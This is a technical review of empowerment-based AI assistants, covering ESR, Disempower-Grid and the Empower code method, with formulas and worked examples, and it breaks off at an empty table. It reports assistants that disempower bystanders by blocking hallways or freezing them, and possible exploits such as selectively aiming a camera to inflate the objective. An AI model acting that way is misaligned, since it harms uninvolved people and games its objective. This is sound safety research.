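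In other situations, low immediate choice may mean that the leader knows what it wants. Suppose a leader chooses between two actions by the rule that Reddy and colleagues use for pilots. If the two actions are equally good, immediate choice is 1 bit. If one is better by 2 units, immediate choice falls to 0.53 bits, and if it is better by 5 units, to 0.06 bits, even though the leader still has the same two options. An altruist that maximized immediate choice would prefer situations in which the leader doesn't care which action it takes, and could raise its score by removing the better option's advantage.

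Immediate choice needs almost no model of what actions cause, but it makes the large assumption that an undecided leader has several good options. This holds in tag when the leader has escaped and several directions are equally good. But someone lost in a building also has high entropy, because they have no idea where the exit is and several directions look equally good to them. An altruist that maximizes immediate choice would have no reason to put up a sign for them.

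### What later researchers did with it

Yang and colleagues trained assistants on discrete and entropic choice in a set of gridworlds that also contain a bystander. Their assistants replaced the learned table with sampled rollouts in which the person moves at random. This makes the score independent of the person's habits, but the assistants no longer learn from those habits. The study therefore tests the objective without the errors that come from learning by watching. Both choice measures still produced assistants that increased the person's influence and reduced the bystander's. The tag experiment could not have revealed this problem, because the other agents in it are pursuers, whom the assistant is meant to hinder.

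*Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (2024) includes Franzmeyer and colleagues' definition of altruism among the few that could scale up without human supervision, but it proposes that an agent instead maximize the rewards of everyone it knows. The altruist would then have a reason to let the leader into the corridor, where the leader's reward is. But it would have to estimate each person's reward function, policy, and current and future states, so it would face the goal-inference problems that Franzmeyer and colleagues set out to avoid.

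## The kitchen assistant that learns what the person's actions change

Franzmeyer and colleagues left the person's actions out of their measure because an assistant would struggle to identify them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* includes the actions but drops the explicit dynamics model. Its method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), raises the person's effective empowerment, the version based on how people actually behave. Instead of a simulator or a table of observed moves, ESR uses neural networks that learn from records of play which later states tend to follow which situations. The assistant's reward comes from comparing two of the networks' predictions. The assistant therefore still estimates what the person's actions lead to, but the estimate is spread over the networks' weights, where a mistake is harder to find than in a table.

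### Two predictions and the difference between them

Each record contains a state s, the assistant's action, the person's action, and a state g from later in the same run. The gap between s and g is random and averages about ten steps if γ is 0.9.

Three networks turn these records into lists of numbers. φ takes the state and both actions, φ′ takes the state and only the assistant's action, and ψ takes the later state. ESR scores how well a situation fits a later state by multiplying the list from φ or φ′ by the list from ψ, entry by entry, and adding up the products.

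The networks learn by contrastive learning, which is a matching exercise. Given a batch of situations and a batch of later states, they have to pick the state that really followed each situation. Training increases

log [ exp(score of the true pair) / Σ exp(score of the situation with each later state) ],

together with the same expression for the reverse exercise, which starts from a later state and picks the situation it came from. The networks do all of this once with the person's action as a clue and once without it.

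After perfect training on unlimited data, the scores would be

φ · ψ = log [ P(g | s, both actions) / P(g) ] − log C₁

φ′ · ψ = log [ P(g | s, assistant's action) / P(g) ] − log C₂,

where P(g) is how common g is in the records as a whole and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Subtracting the second from the first removes P(g) and gives the reward:

(φ − φ′) · ψ = log [ P(g | s, both actions) / P(g | s, assistant's action) ] + log (C₂ / C₁).

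Suppose the person is standing between a pot and a stack of plates, and ten steps from now either an onion will be in the pot or a plate will be on the counter. If we don't know the person's next step, each outcome has probability 0.5. A step towards the pot raises the probability of the onion to 0.9, and a step towards the plates does the same for the plate. If we ignore the constants, the reward is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits when the likely outcome follows and log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits when the other does. The average is 0.53 bits, the same as for the panel with two unreliable buttons.

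The assistant uses reinforcement learning to maximize the discounted sum of these rewards, so it can accept a low reward now to put the person in a better position later. A greedy version that considered only the current step did far worse. Performance also fell, especially on grids with many blocks, when the researchers removed the assistant's own action from the networks' inputs. They suspect this made the estimates noisier.

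The predictions cover everything both parties do between s and g. When the assistant changes its policy, old records no longer match what would happen, so ESR has to keep collecting new ones.

ESR also has the problem of the lift and the guard, because its networks learn what follows an action, not what it causes. The method assumes that the person and the assistant share a state. Under that assumption, the person can't act on something missing from the records, such as the guard's presence. But the records usually omit the person's goal, which affects both what the person does now and where they end up.

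### When the constants matter

The researchers argue that C₁ and C₂ are harmless because they shift the estimate by a fixed amount, which doesn't change the best policy. This is true if every run lasts equally long, but if a run ends when the person reaches their goal, a fixed amount per step adds up to more in a longer run. With a discount factor of 0.9, an extra 0.1 bits per step adds 1 bit to an endless run and 0.41 bits to a run that ends after five steps. The assistant would therefore have a small incentive to stop the person from finishing. If the constant were negative, the assistant would have an incentive to end the run early.

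The reverse matching exercise keeps the constant in the network's scores the same across situations. If the network adds 3 to every score for one situation, the ranking of later states for that situation stays the same, so the shift doesn't affect the first exercise. The reverse exercise compares different situations for the same later state, so the shift produces wrong answers.

Real training is imperfect, so some of the error will still vary. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use the same difference of two scores but train with only the first exercise. Their leftover terms, C₁(s, a) and C₂(s), can change with the state and the action. Their estimate is accurate only if the difference between these terms averages roughly zero, which they note is not guaranteed when training is imperfect or uses a limited number of alternatives.

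An error that varies with the state acts as a bonus for going to particular states. Suppose the person's effective empowerment is 0.5 bits beside the serving hatch and 0.3 beside the stove, but the networks overestimate it by 0.3 bits at the stove. The assistant will then try to keep the person at the stove. Even small errors can matter, because they accumulate over time. The earlier limit of 2ε on the loss from one choice becomes 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 1 bit for ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9.

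Such errors are likely when there are few records and the networks can memorize them. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a related network to identify an agent's behaviour from where it started and where it went. In continuous environments, the network overfitted to the starting state, and the agents did better when the researchers gave the network other states along the route instead of the starting state.

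### What the reward theorem promises

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also offers a theorem that links effective empowerment to how well the person does:

√E ≤ (β/e) · J, or equivalently J ≥ (e/β) · √E.

E is the discounted sum over time of effective empowerment, in nats. J is the person's average reward over all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. β measures how strongly the person favours better actions, and e is about 2.718.

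The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The person's possible goals are spread uniformly, so no state is more likely to be valuable than another.
- Some combination of the person's and the assistant's policies can reach every state.
- The person is noisily rational, in the sense that Reddy and colleagues assume for pilots.
- The horizon is long enough, which means that γ is close to 1.

A kitchen doesn't fit these assumptions very well. Nobody cares about most arrangements of onions and plates. The proof also assumes that the distant future doesn't depend on the current state, so it doesn't cover mistakes that nobody can undo.

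The E in the theorem is the true value, not the networks' estimate. If β is 5 and the networks estimate E at 0.5 nats, the theorem seems to guarantee an average reward of at least 0.38. But if E is really 0.1 nats, the guarantee is only 0.17. An underestimate of E still gives a valid guarantee, but the optimizer's curse makes overestimates more likely. The guarantee also weakens as the person gets better at choosing. With β = 50 and E = 0.5 nats, it is below 0.04.

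A noisily rational person knows what their actions do, so the theorem does not apply to someone like the pilot who has left and right reversed.

There also seems to be a gap in the proof. It first shows that, in the long run, the person's actions carry no more information about the future than they do about the person's goal. It then shows that noisily rational choices can carry at most (β/e)² nats about the goal. The last step replaces this limit with (β/e × average reward)², which is smaller because the average reward is below 1. The earlier steps don't justify this smaller limit.

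Suppose, for example, that there are two equally likely goals, each with its own button, and β is 1. The person presses the right button 73% of the time, so the press gives 0.111 nats of information about the goal, which is more than the smaller limit of (0.73/e)², or 0.072. This doesn't refute the theorem, because two fixed goals aren't spread in the way it assumes, but the proof is missing an argument for its final step. Song and colleagues rely on the same proof for their version of the theorem.

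*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes three of the ESR researchers, proves a different bound. The setting has no assistant, only an agent that has learned a set of skills and picks the best one after finding out what is rewarded. If there are finitely many states and the rewards favour none of them in advance, the agent's average reward is at least about half the mutual information, in nats, between the chosen skill and the later state.

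They stress that it is a lower bound and doesn't rank situations. In one example, an agent can reach either of two places reliably from one starting point, and any of three places less reliably from another. The first starting point gives the agent more empowerment, but the second gives a higher average reward. They also prove that the link between empowerment and reward can fail completely when the rewards favour some states over others, or when states are continuous. For example, a person who could set a plate down at any of 1,000 distinguishable points within a centimetre would have about 10 bits of control, but that control wouldn't help them serve soup.

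### More blocks, and a shared kitchen

The first experiments extend the block-moving task of Du and colleagues from 2 blocks to 5, 7 and 10. With 2 blocks, ESR and the older method, Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), reached similar final rewards, although ESR learned more slowly. With more blocks, ESR did significantly better, while AvE did worse than an assistant that moved blocks at random. Two assistants that inferred the person's goal or reward also failed on every version except the easiest.

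The researchers conclude that AvE doesn't scale. That may be right, but AvE did worse than random moves, which suggests a systematic error. If crowded grids only made its estimates noisier, it should have done about as well as random moves. AvE's assumption that the person moves at random could be responsible, but the two methods differ in too many ways for the comparison to show this.

The second set of experiments uses Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen and score points by cooking and serving dishes. The simulated person imitates recorded human players. The table gives the average score for each kitchen layout.

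| Layout | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%. The random assistant scored 69.26 in the Cramped Room, so the simulated person could manage quite well with a partner who was no real help. AvE scored 5.13 there, which means it seriously hindered the person. Reward inference also hindered the person, but less. In the Coordination Ring, AvE's shortfall is within the margin of error.

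In one scene from the Coordination Ring, one pot is nearly full and another is empty. The assistant waits until the person puts an onion in the empty pot, then adds one of its own. Adding to the fuller pot might have produced a soup sooner, but effective empowerment favours helping with the pot the person has chosen because that gives their action more effect.

These are good results for a method that is never given the game's score. But the people were simulated, and the assistant could observe every action they took. The researchers list both as limitations, and the second is serious outside a game. If a camera system recorded some reaches for a knife as reaches for a spoon, the networks would learn a mixture of the two actions' consequences. The researchers also warn that an assistant able to limit its own observations might exploit the objective. For example, it could point its camera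 at the part of the kitchen where the person's actions have the most visible effect.

### Checking the estimates against direct counts

The researchers take ESR's higher scores as evidence that it estimates empowerment well, but they don't compare its estimates with exact values. Song and colleagues make that comparison for their version, which measures the effective empowerment of language model agents. Their study has no assistant, only agents playing text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. Both games are small enough to calculate the mutual information directly by counting how often each action led to each state.

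The estimates ranked states in nearly the same order as the counts, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. The typical error was 0.056 bits in the gridworld and 0.158 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. When the researchers varied the wording of the game's descriptions, the learned estimator's errors fell slightly, to 0.048 and 0.127 bits. Counting had much larger errors, 0.302 and 0.438 bits, because it treated every new wording as a new state.

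An error of 0.158 bits is large for this puzzle. In a related test, agents that reasoned step by step averaged only 0.29 bits of effective empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi, and those that didn't averaged 0.09. The estimator is therefore better at ranking states than at measuring the differences between them. The direct counts come from the agents' own recorded play, so agreement with them shows that the networks summarize that play accurately, but not that their estimates are accurate for actions the agents rarely took.

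Exact values aren't available for the more realistic tests, but some of the estimates are clearly wrong. In one test, an agent logged in to a shop's administration page. Typing a valid username or password scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing an invalid one scored −0.094, although the true value can't be negative. Underestimating every value by the same amount wouldn't affect the choice between actions, but the errors in the two games varied from state to state.

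High estimates can be misleading even when they are accurate. In a test on a copy of the Reddit website, one model went to outside websites in 40% of its runs. It scored high on empowerment but did poorly on its tasks. In a customer-service test where every model failed nearly all the tasks, the smaller models made up various invalid commands and got various error messages back. Their actions did influence what they saw next, so their empowerment looked high. An assistant that maximized empowerment for a confused person could raise the score by making the error messages more varied.

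### Options the person rarely uses

Effective empowerment weights each action by how often the person takes it. Suppose the wheelchair user in the earlier building, where the lift now works, visits the two ground-floor rooms equally often and takes the lift one time in a hundred, to any of the six rooms upstairs. The lift is worth 2 bits under ordinary empowerment, because it raises the number of reachable rooms from two to eight, but about 0.10 bits under effective empowerment. An error of the size that Song and colleagues found in the Tower of Hanoi could easily hide a value that small.

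Rare actions also leave few records. A thousand recorded choices would include about ten lift journeys, or fewer than two for each room upstairs, so the networks would have to estimate much of what the lift does from similar situations.

More data wouldn't help with an option the person never uses, because its effective empowerment is exactly 0. Even with a perfect estimator, the assistant would have no reason to keep crates away from a fire exit that nobody has needed yet.

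The case for ESR's approach is that people act for reasons. A noisily rational person soon starts using a newly opened route if it leads somewhere they want to go, and the assistant then learns to value the route. The simulated person in the block task behaves roughly like this. The bias is more dangerous when people don't notice a new option, have given up trying it, or will need it only later.

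Ignoring unused options can also be an advantage. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* describes a person with four possible goals and an assistant that can enable one of two interfaces for three steps. The first lets the person reach any of the goals. The second is a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. Ordinary empowerment is 3.70 bits for the first interface and 9 bits for the switchboard, so an assistant that maximized it would enable the switchboard and leave every goal out of reach. But the person keeps trying to reach their goal and never touches the switches, so the influence they actually exert is 2 bits with the first interface and 0 with the switchboard, and effective empowerment would favour the first. This result depends on the person's behaviour, and it could reverse if they flipped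 switches at random while they waited.

Later methods have used both measures. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), by some of the same researchers, keeps effective empowerment but measures it only one step ahead. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* returns to the maximum, because an estimate based on current behaviour can fall far below what an agent could achieve. Its method learns 50 skills from recorded runs, with the aim that they lead to places as different as possible. It can count a long route that nobody has travelled in full, as long as the records cover each part.

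In a simulated maze, the resulting map of empowerment looked plausible, with high values at junctions and low ones in dead ends. A contrastive estimator similar to ESR's, adapted to the same recorded data, was noisy and showed only the broad pattern. The researchers judged the maps by eye because exact values can't be computed in these environments. They used the estimates to guide an agent's own exploration, not to help anyone. Their method also penalizes skills for departing from the recorded actions, because the records don't show what other actions would do. If nobody in the records ever took the lift, this method couldn't reliably value it either.

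## The assistant in a shared room: assuming that others move at random

In Overcooked, the simulated cook shared the kitchen only with the assistant. Homes, hospitals and offices usually contain other people, whose movements affect what the person being helped can do. Yang and colleagues study what happens to these other people in Disempower-Grid, the set of gridworlds where they also tested the choice measures. The assistants in these gridworlds estimate empowerment as if everyone moved at random.

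Each grid contains an assistant, the user it helps and a bystander. The user and the bystander each earn a reward of 1 for reaching their own goal, and neither reward depends on the other. Walls and boxes block the way. Some assistants have a body that takes up a cell, and they can move boxes next to them. Others have no body and can move any box in the grid to an adjacent free cell. In some versions the assistant can also freeze the bystander for a few steps.

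Yang and colleagues first posted the study in November 2025 as *When Empowerment Disempowers*. That version used a few hand-designed layouts and 110 variations of one of them. The user and bystander followed policies learned by trial and error. The revised version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), adds a formal definition of disempowerment and a theorem, and tests the assistants on hundreds of automatically generated layouts. The user and bystander now plan their paths with A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route.

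### A loss relative to another assistant

The revised version measures an agent's effective empowerment in state s over its next H actions:

E(s) = I(A₀, …, A_{H−1}; S_H | S₀ = s).

J is the discounted sum of E over an episode. The assistant learns a policy π that maximizes the user's J. The bystander's disempowerment is

D = J_bystander(π_ref) − J_bystander(π),

where π_ref is the policy of a reference assistant in the same environment. If D is positive, the assistant has disempowered the bystander.

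In the experiments the reference assistant acts at random, and this affects what counts as harm. Suppose a box blocks the bystander's way out, and their empowerment is 1 bit with the box there and 2 bits without it. If a random assistant has moved the box half of the time, the reference value is 1.5 bits. An assistant that never touches the box then counts as disempowering the bystander by 0.5 bits, although it has done nothing to them. If a random assistant tended to get in the bystander's way, the comparison would be too lenient.

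The theorem concerns what Yang and colleagues call tradeoff actions. Compared with the reference assistant, such an action raises the user's long-run empowerment by at least δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B. Let η be the extra probability that the learned assistant gives to these actions, added up over all the states it visits. Let ε be the most that the bystander can gain from everything else the assistant does. The theorem states that

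if η δ_B > ε, then D > 0.

An assistant disempowers the bystander if it chooses tradeoff actions often enough for the losses to outweigh any gains. One special case is a bottleneck that the assistant controls, such as a narrow hallway it can block with a box.

As stated, the condition seems to count some losses more than once. The loss assigned to an action includes the effects of everything that follows it, so one later loss counts at every step leading up to it. Suppose the assistant makes a move that adds 2 bits to the bystander's total, then takes four more steps, the last of which blocks a passage and loses the bystander 1 bit. The reference assistant would have done neither, and would have turned back at any point along the way. If the user benefits from the blocked passage, each of the four steps is a tradeoff action with a loss of 1 bit. This makes η δ_B equal to 4, well above the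 gain of at most 2, so the theorem predicts a loss even though the bystander ends up 1 bit better off.

Attributing to each action only its own effect would fix this. The theorem would then show little more than that the bystander loses overall when their losses exceed their gains. It would still not predict how often this happens, which depends on the layout, what the assistant can do and how it estimates empowerment.

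### One chosen step and two random ones

The assistant can't easily compute effective empowerment from the definition, so it uses simulated rollouts with a horizon of three steps. To score the user, it takes each of the user's possible first actions in turn and simulates many rollouts that begin with it. Everyone else's first action is random. In the second and third steps everyone moves at random, including the user. The assistant records only the cell where the user ends up, and then computes

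Ê = (1/|A|) Σ_a Σ_x p(x | a) log₂ [p(x | a) / p(x)],

where |A| is the number of actions, p(x | a) is how often the user ended in cell x after starting with action a, and p(x) is the average of this over all first actions.

This quantity differs from the one in the definition, which uses the whole sequence of actions and people's actual behavior. Here only the first action carries information, and the two random steps add noise to its effect.

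Suppose the user is in a long corridor and can step left, step right or stay put. Someone who plans three steps ahead can end up in any of seven cells, so their empowerment is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, but the random rollouts give only 0.33 bits.

The estimate is too low by a proportion that depends on the layout. If that proportion were constant, the assistant would still choose the right act. Suppose the user is shut in a single cell, and the assistant can either open a dead-end passage three cells long on the user's right or open one cell on each side.

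| Act | A user who plans | Random rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Open the three-cell passage | 4 cells, 2 bits | 0.09 bits |
| Open one cell on each side | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 0.16 bits |

The assistant opens the two side cells, and the user loses 0.42 bits. A random walker rarely reaches the end of the passage. Even if its first step is to the right, it has only a one in nine chance of being there after three steps, while a user who wants to reach the end always can.

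The rollouts apparently treat the assistant as random too. Franzmeyer and colleagues' altruist assumed that it would stand still, so it could count the benefit of holding a door open. An assistant that assumes it will move at random counts less of that benefit, because it might leave the door. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* instead averages over the assistant's actual policy, which avoids the problem as long as the assistant can predict its own behaviour.

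The suite also uses these rollouts to measure the bystander's empowerment, so the measure of harm depends on the same assumption as the assistant's help. If an assistant took the three-cell passage from a bystander and gave them the two side cells, the suite would record a gain in empowerment. The rewards for reaching goals provide a check that doesn't depend on the rollouts.

### Who will be in the way

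Assuming random movement also gives a poor forecast of where other people will be. Suppose the user wants to go through a doorway, and the bystander is two cells away from the doorway and walking straight towards it. The bystander will be in the doorway after two steps, but the rollouts give this a probability of 4%, because a random mover with five actions (four directions and staying put) would have to pick the right one twice.

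The assistant can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If the bystander is in the doorway and on their way out, they will be gone after one step. But in the rollouts, two of their four directions run into the door frame, so they often fail to move, and sometimes they leave and come back. The rollouts therefore give a 44% chance that the doorway is occupied after two steps.

Guckelsberger and colleagues also assumed that the player moves at random when modelling their adversarial game character. This is a natural default for an assistant that isn't supposed to know anyone's goals. Predicting the bystander better would require some idea of where they are going, which brings back the goal inference that empowerment was meant to avoid.

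One alternative is to assume that other agents want control over their own futures. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat each agent's actions as a signal to its own future state and everyone else's actions as interference. In the simplest case, with one dimension and normally distributed noise, an agent's empowerment is

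½ log₂(1 + P / (N + Q)),

where P is the strength of the agent's own effect on its future state, N is the ordinary noise and Q is the strength of the interference. With P = 3 and N = 1, an agent on its own has 1 bit. If others add interference of Q = 2, it has 0.5 bits. The best way for each agent to spread its actions depends on how the others spread theirs, so the method adjusts the agents in turn until none can gain by changing alone, which is a Nash equilibrium.

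Shah and colleagues tested this on two motorized pendulums joined by an elastic tendon. When both agents maximized their own empowerment and one motor was much stronger, the stronger agent tended to hold itself upright and restrain the weaker one. When the right-hand agent maximized the left-hand agent's empowerment instead, the left-hand pendulum reached the upright position across a much wider range of motor strengths. In a simulated flock of 100 agents, all but one maximized the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose, while the others gave up their freedom of direction and lined up with each other.

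This treats other agents more carefully than assuming they move at random, and it includes how strongly each one can affect the others. But the agents it models spread their actions to maximize their control, and a bystander walking to a doorway isn't doing that. When an agent chooses its next action, the method also assumes that all the others do nothing.

### How often the bystander lost out

Yang and colleagues trained assistants on 400 generated layouts, in four versions of the environment that differ in what the assistant can do. They compared an assistant that maximizes the user's empowerment with one that observes the user's goal. The second assistant represents goal inference that never makes a mistake.

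The empowerment assistant disempowered the bystander in 43%, 56%, 31% and 27% of layouts in the four versions, and the goal-inference assistant did so in 49%, 61%, 58% and 96%.

Helping one person can therefore hurt another even when the assistant knows exactly what the first person wants. The results also suggest that more powerful assistants don't always do more harm. In the last version, where the assistant can freeze the bystander, the empowerment assistant had its lowest rate of harm and the goal-inference assistant had its highest.

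The first two gaps between the assistants, of 6 and 5 percentage points, could easily be due to chance. Even if each rate came from all 400 layouts, neither gap would be significant in an ordinary test that treated the two sets of results as independent. The gaps of 27 and 69 points are far too large to be due to chance.

The individual rates are harder to interpret, because Yang and colleagues don't state how large a loss has to be for a layout to count. If any loss counts, an assistant with no effect on the bystander would score around 50% from sampling noise alone. A rate of 43% or 56% would then be little evidence of whether the assistant does harm overall, though individual losses could still be large. The 96% rate is high whatever the threshold.

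The layouts also leave the bystander with more to lose than the user. The program that generates the layouts starts the user in a spot with few exits and puts boxes around the user. It places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path and rejects any layout in which the bystander can't reach their goal. Moving boxes is therefore likely to help the user but unlikely to help the bystander. This is a sensible way to look for a problem, but the rates don't estimate how often it would occur in an ordinary building.

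In the first version of the study, the assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110 variations of a layout with a narrow hallway. It pushed a box into the hallway and left it there, although stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. In the other four variations, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box there. The assistant disempowered the bystander even when the two people had different goals, so the cause was the hallway rather than a conflict over what they wanted.

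### A wrong assumption that may protect the bystander

Yang and colleagues suggest that the random rollouts explain why the empowerment assistant did much less harm when it could freeze people. An assistant that thinks the bystander moves at random has little to gain from freezing them.

The doorway shows how this could work. The bystander is two cells away and will be in the user's path in two steps. Freezing the bystander lowers the true chance of a blocked doorway from 100% to 0. In the rollouts, where the bystander moves at random, it lowers the chance only from 4% to 0, so freezing hardly changes the user's estimated empowerment. The goal-inference assistant presumably learns from whether the user reaches the goal, which reflects the full benefit of freezing.

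If this is right, the inaccurate model protects the bystander and a more accurate one would put them at risk. This would be the second false model to improve behaviour, after the dungeon companion's altered health rules. But nobody designed this one to do so, and the same assumption can also make behaviour worse. Suppose the bystander is beside the doorway and walking away from it. They will not be in the user's path, so there is no reason to freeze them. But the rollouts give them a 20% chance of stepping into the doorway next, so freezing them looks useful to the assistant.

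The first version of the study also provides some evidence against the hypothesis. It also used random rollouts, yet the empowerment assistant learned to freeze the bystander in the hand-designed layout with freezing. The assistant did this more often as training went on, while the user's estimated empowerment rose and the bystander's fell.

This can happen because the bystander moves at random only within the three steps of each estimate. Between estimates, they walk to their real goal. When they step into the doorway, the user's estimated empowerment drops, and so does the assistant's reward. The assistant can learn by trial and error that freezing the bystander prevents this, without predicting it. The random rollouts may therefore weaken the incentive to freeze people, but they don't remove it.

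No experiment has varied the assumption that others move at random, so it is unknown how much of the harm comes from that assumption and how much from the objective. The objective can clearly cause some of it on its own, because an assistant that cares only about the user would have no reason to keep the hallway clear for anyone else, even if it predicted their movements perfectly. The goal-inference assistant, whose objective isn't the user's empowerment, also did harm in about half of the layouts or more.

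Separating the effect of the objective from the effect of the rollouts would take four assistants trained on the same layouts. Two would maximize the user's empowerment, one with random rollouts and one with rollouts in which people plan their paths. The other two would do the same for the user and bystander together. Comparing the assistants by how many goals each person reached would favour neither kind of rollout. If the freezing hypothesis is correct, the user-only assistant should freeze the bystander more often with the more accurate, planned rollouts than with random ones.

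### Counting the bystander as well

The obvious remedy is to include the bystander in the assistant's objective. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), a one-page conference abstract that came before the full study, announces extensions of empowerment that help one person without harming another. The full study tests one of these, joint empowerment, in which the assistant maximizes the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment.

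They tried it on the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them (p < 0.001) and didn't change significantly in the other 48% (p = 0.10). The counts are reversed in the appendix to the first version, with a rise in 51 layouts and no rise in 55, but this makes little difference to the conclusion.

In the layouts where the bystander's empowerment rose, it ended up only about 2% higher than with a random assistant. Joint empowerment mostly prevents harm and gives the bystander little extra help.

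The rewards show the same pattern and don't depend on the random rollouts. Across the 106 layouts, the bystander reached more goals than with the original assistant and the user reached fewer (p < 0.001 for both). In the one layout that Yang and colleagues show in detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant. Whether the user should accept less help for the bystander's sake depends on whom the assistant is supposed to serve. A plain sum weights the two people equally, so a bit gained by one offsets a bit lost by the other.

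Yang and colleagues credit the idea to van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, but the quantity there is different. It is the capacity of a single channel from everybody's actions, taken together, to the next state:

max I(S′; A₁, …, Aₙ).

Suppose a user and a bystander each have a button, and a lamp is on when exactly one of them is pressing. Together they fully control the lamp, so the channel from their joint actions to the lamp has a capacity of 1 bit. If each assumes that the other presses at random half of the time, neither has any influence on the lamp, and their individual empowerments sum to 0. An assistant using the sum would see no reason to repair the lamp. If the bystander never pressed their button, the user alone would have 1 bit of control, but the assumption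 of random presses would still put the user's empowerment at 0.

van der Heiden and colleagues also used their measure for another purpose. They added it to the reward in cooperative tasks, such as spreading out to cover different landmarks, and found that agents earned higher rewards during training. All the agents in those tasks share one reward. The results therefore don't show what would happen between a user and a bystander with separate goals.

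Joint empowerment requires the assistant to know which actions each bystander can take, and Yang and colleagues doubt that this is realistic with several bystanders. In the wheelchair example, the assistant had to get only one person's abilities right. If the wheelchair user were a bystander and the assistant thought they could walk, it could block the lift with its boxes and still count all the upstairs rooms as within their reach. Including the bystander in the objective would not protect them, because the assistant's estimate of their empowerment would not change.

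## The code assistant that predicts what the programmer will write

An assistant that suggests code has to make predictions about the programmer it is helping, unlike one that models a bystander as moving at random and so doesn't have to guess where they are going. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* presents a method called Empower, in which the assistant writes only what the programmer would almost certainly have written next and leaves the rest to them. The assistant is a language model, which assigns probabilities to the next token (a word, part of a word or symbol).

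### Writing the obvious part and stopping

The training requires finished programs, but no ratings and no stated goals. Empower cuts each program at a random point, and a second language model, the scorer, gives a probability for each token after the cut. The surprise of a token with probability p is −log₂ p bits. A certain token has a surprise of 0, and one with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 1 bit. The assistant trains on the longest continuation whose total surprise stays below a threshold η:

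i* = the largest i for which −log₂ π̂(next i tokens | program so far) < η,

where π̂ is the scorer's probability. In the experiments, the scorer is the assistant's own model before this training. It has access to the code before the cut but not to the problem the program solves. With the problem in view, it would find more of the code predictable, and the assistant would learn to write parts that it can only get right by knowing what the programmer wants.

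The link to empowerment runs through the next token. Given the program so far, its effective empowerment is

I(next token; later text) = H(next token) − H(next token | later text) ≤ H(next token).

If every programmer would type a closing bracket at this point, H(next token) is 0, and typing the bracket doesn't influence which program results. If the assistant types it, the programmer sooner reaches a point where their choice matters.

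Ordinary empowerment can't make this distinction. A programmer can type any token at any time, so with 100,000 possible tokens, their one-step empowerment is log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits, everywhere in the program. The effects of the actions are also certain, because accepting a suggestion adds it to the program and rejecting it doesn't. All differences between points in the program therefore come from the scorer's predictions of what the programmer will do. If those predictions are wrong, the assistant helps in the wrong places, even though it is right about the effect of every keystroke.

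### What the upper bound assumes

The inequality always holds, but the assistant has no access to the programmer's true entropy. The paper instead uses the scorer's negative log-probability of the token the programmer actually wrote. This works only if the scorer's probabilities match the programmer's and the value for a single token approximates the average.

Suppose a programmer picks one token nine times in ten and another token otherwise, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. Even a perfect scorer assigns a surprise of 0.15 bits to the common token and 3.32 bits to the rare one, so nine times in ten the estimate is below the entropy it replaces. The average surprise over many programs can't fall below the entropy, however bad the scorer is. But Empower compares each continuation with the threshold separately, so individual estimates can still be too low.

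The bound also doesn't reflect how much a choice matters. The later program usually still contains the token, so H(next token | later text) is close to 0, and the effective empowerment of a token is roughly its entropy. If programmers are evenly split between two variable names and also between two algorithms, each choice counts as 1 bit.

### Who makes a 2-bit decision

Suppose η is 1 bit. Ten routine tokens follow the cut, each with a probability of 0.95. The next token determines how the program stores its data, and programmers choose equally often among four ways of storing it. The routine tokens add up to 0.74 bits and the storage decision would add 2 more, so the training text stops just before that decision.

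If the scorer is overconfident and gives one of the four options a probability of 0.9, that option adds only 0.15 bits, which brings the total to 0.89 bits, below the threshold. The training text then includes this option whenever the programmer chose it, and the assistant learns to make the decision itself.

How often the assistant makes the decision depends on the training programs. If their authors chose each option a quarter of the time, most examples stop before the decision, because the scorer gives the other three options 4.9 bits each. The assistant might then make the decision about one time in four. The result is worse if the authors chose the favoured option nine times in ten but the person being helped would not. The scorer's prediction is then accurate for the authors, and nine examples in ten train the assistant to make the decision.

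This could easily happen, because a language model wrote the training programs in these experiments, one for each of 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. A model's solutions may be less varied than those of many different people. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. After tuning, each model's explanations for the same answer were more alike. The study used multiple-choice questions, so the effect may be different for code.

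The opposite error leaves routine work to the programmer. Suppose a team starts every function with the same logging call, which wasn't in the scorer's training data. If the scorer assigns the first token a probability of 0.4, that token alone adds 1.32 bits, so the training text stops before the call. The programmer then has to type the call every time, even though there is nothing to decide.

The threshold matters as much as the scorer. The table shows where the example's training text ends if more routine tokens follow the decision.

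| Threshold | Accurate scorer | Overconfident scorer |
|---|---|---|
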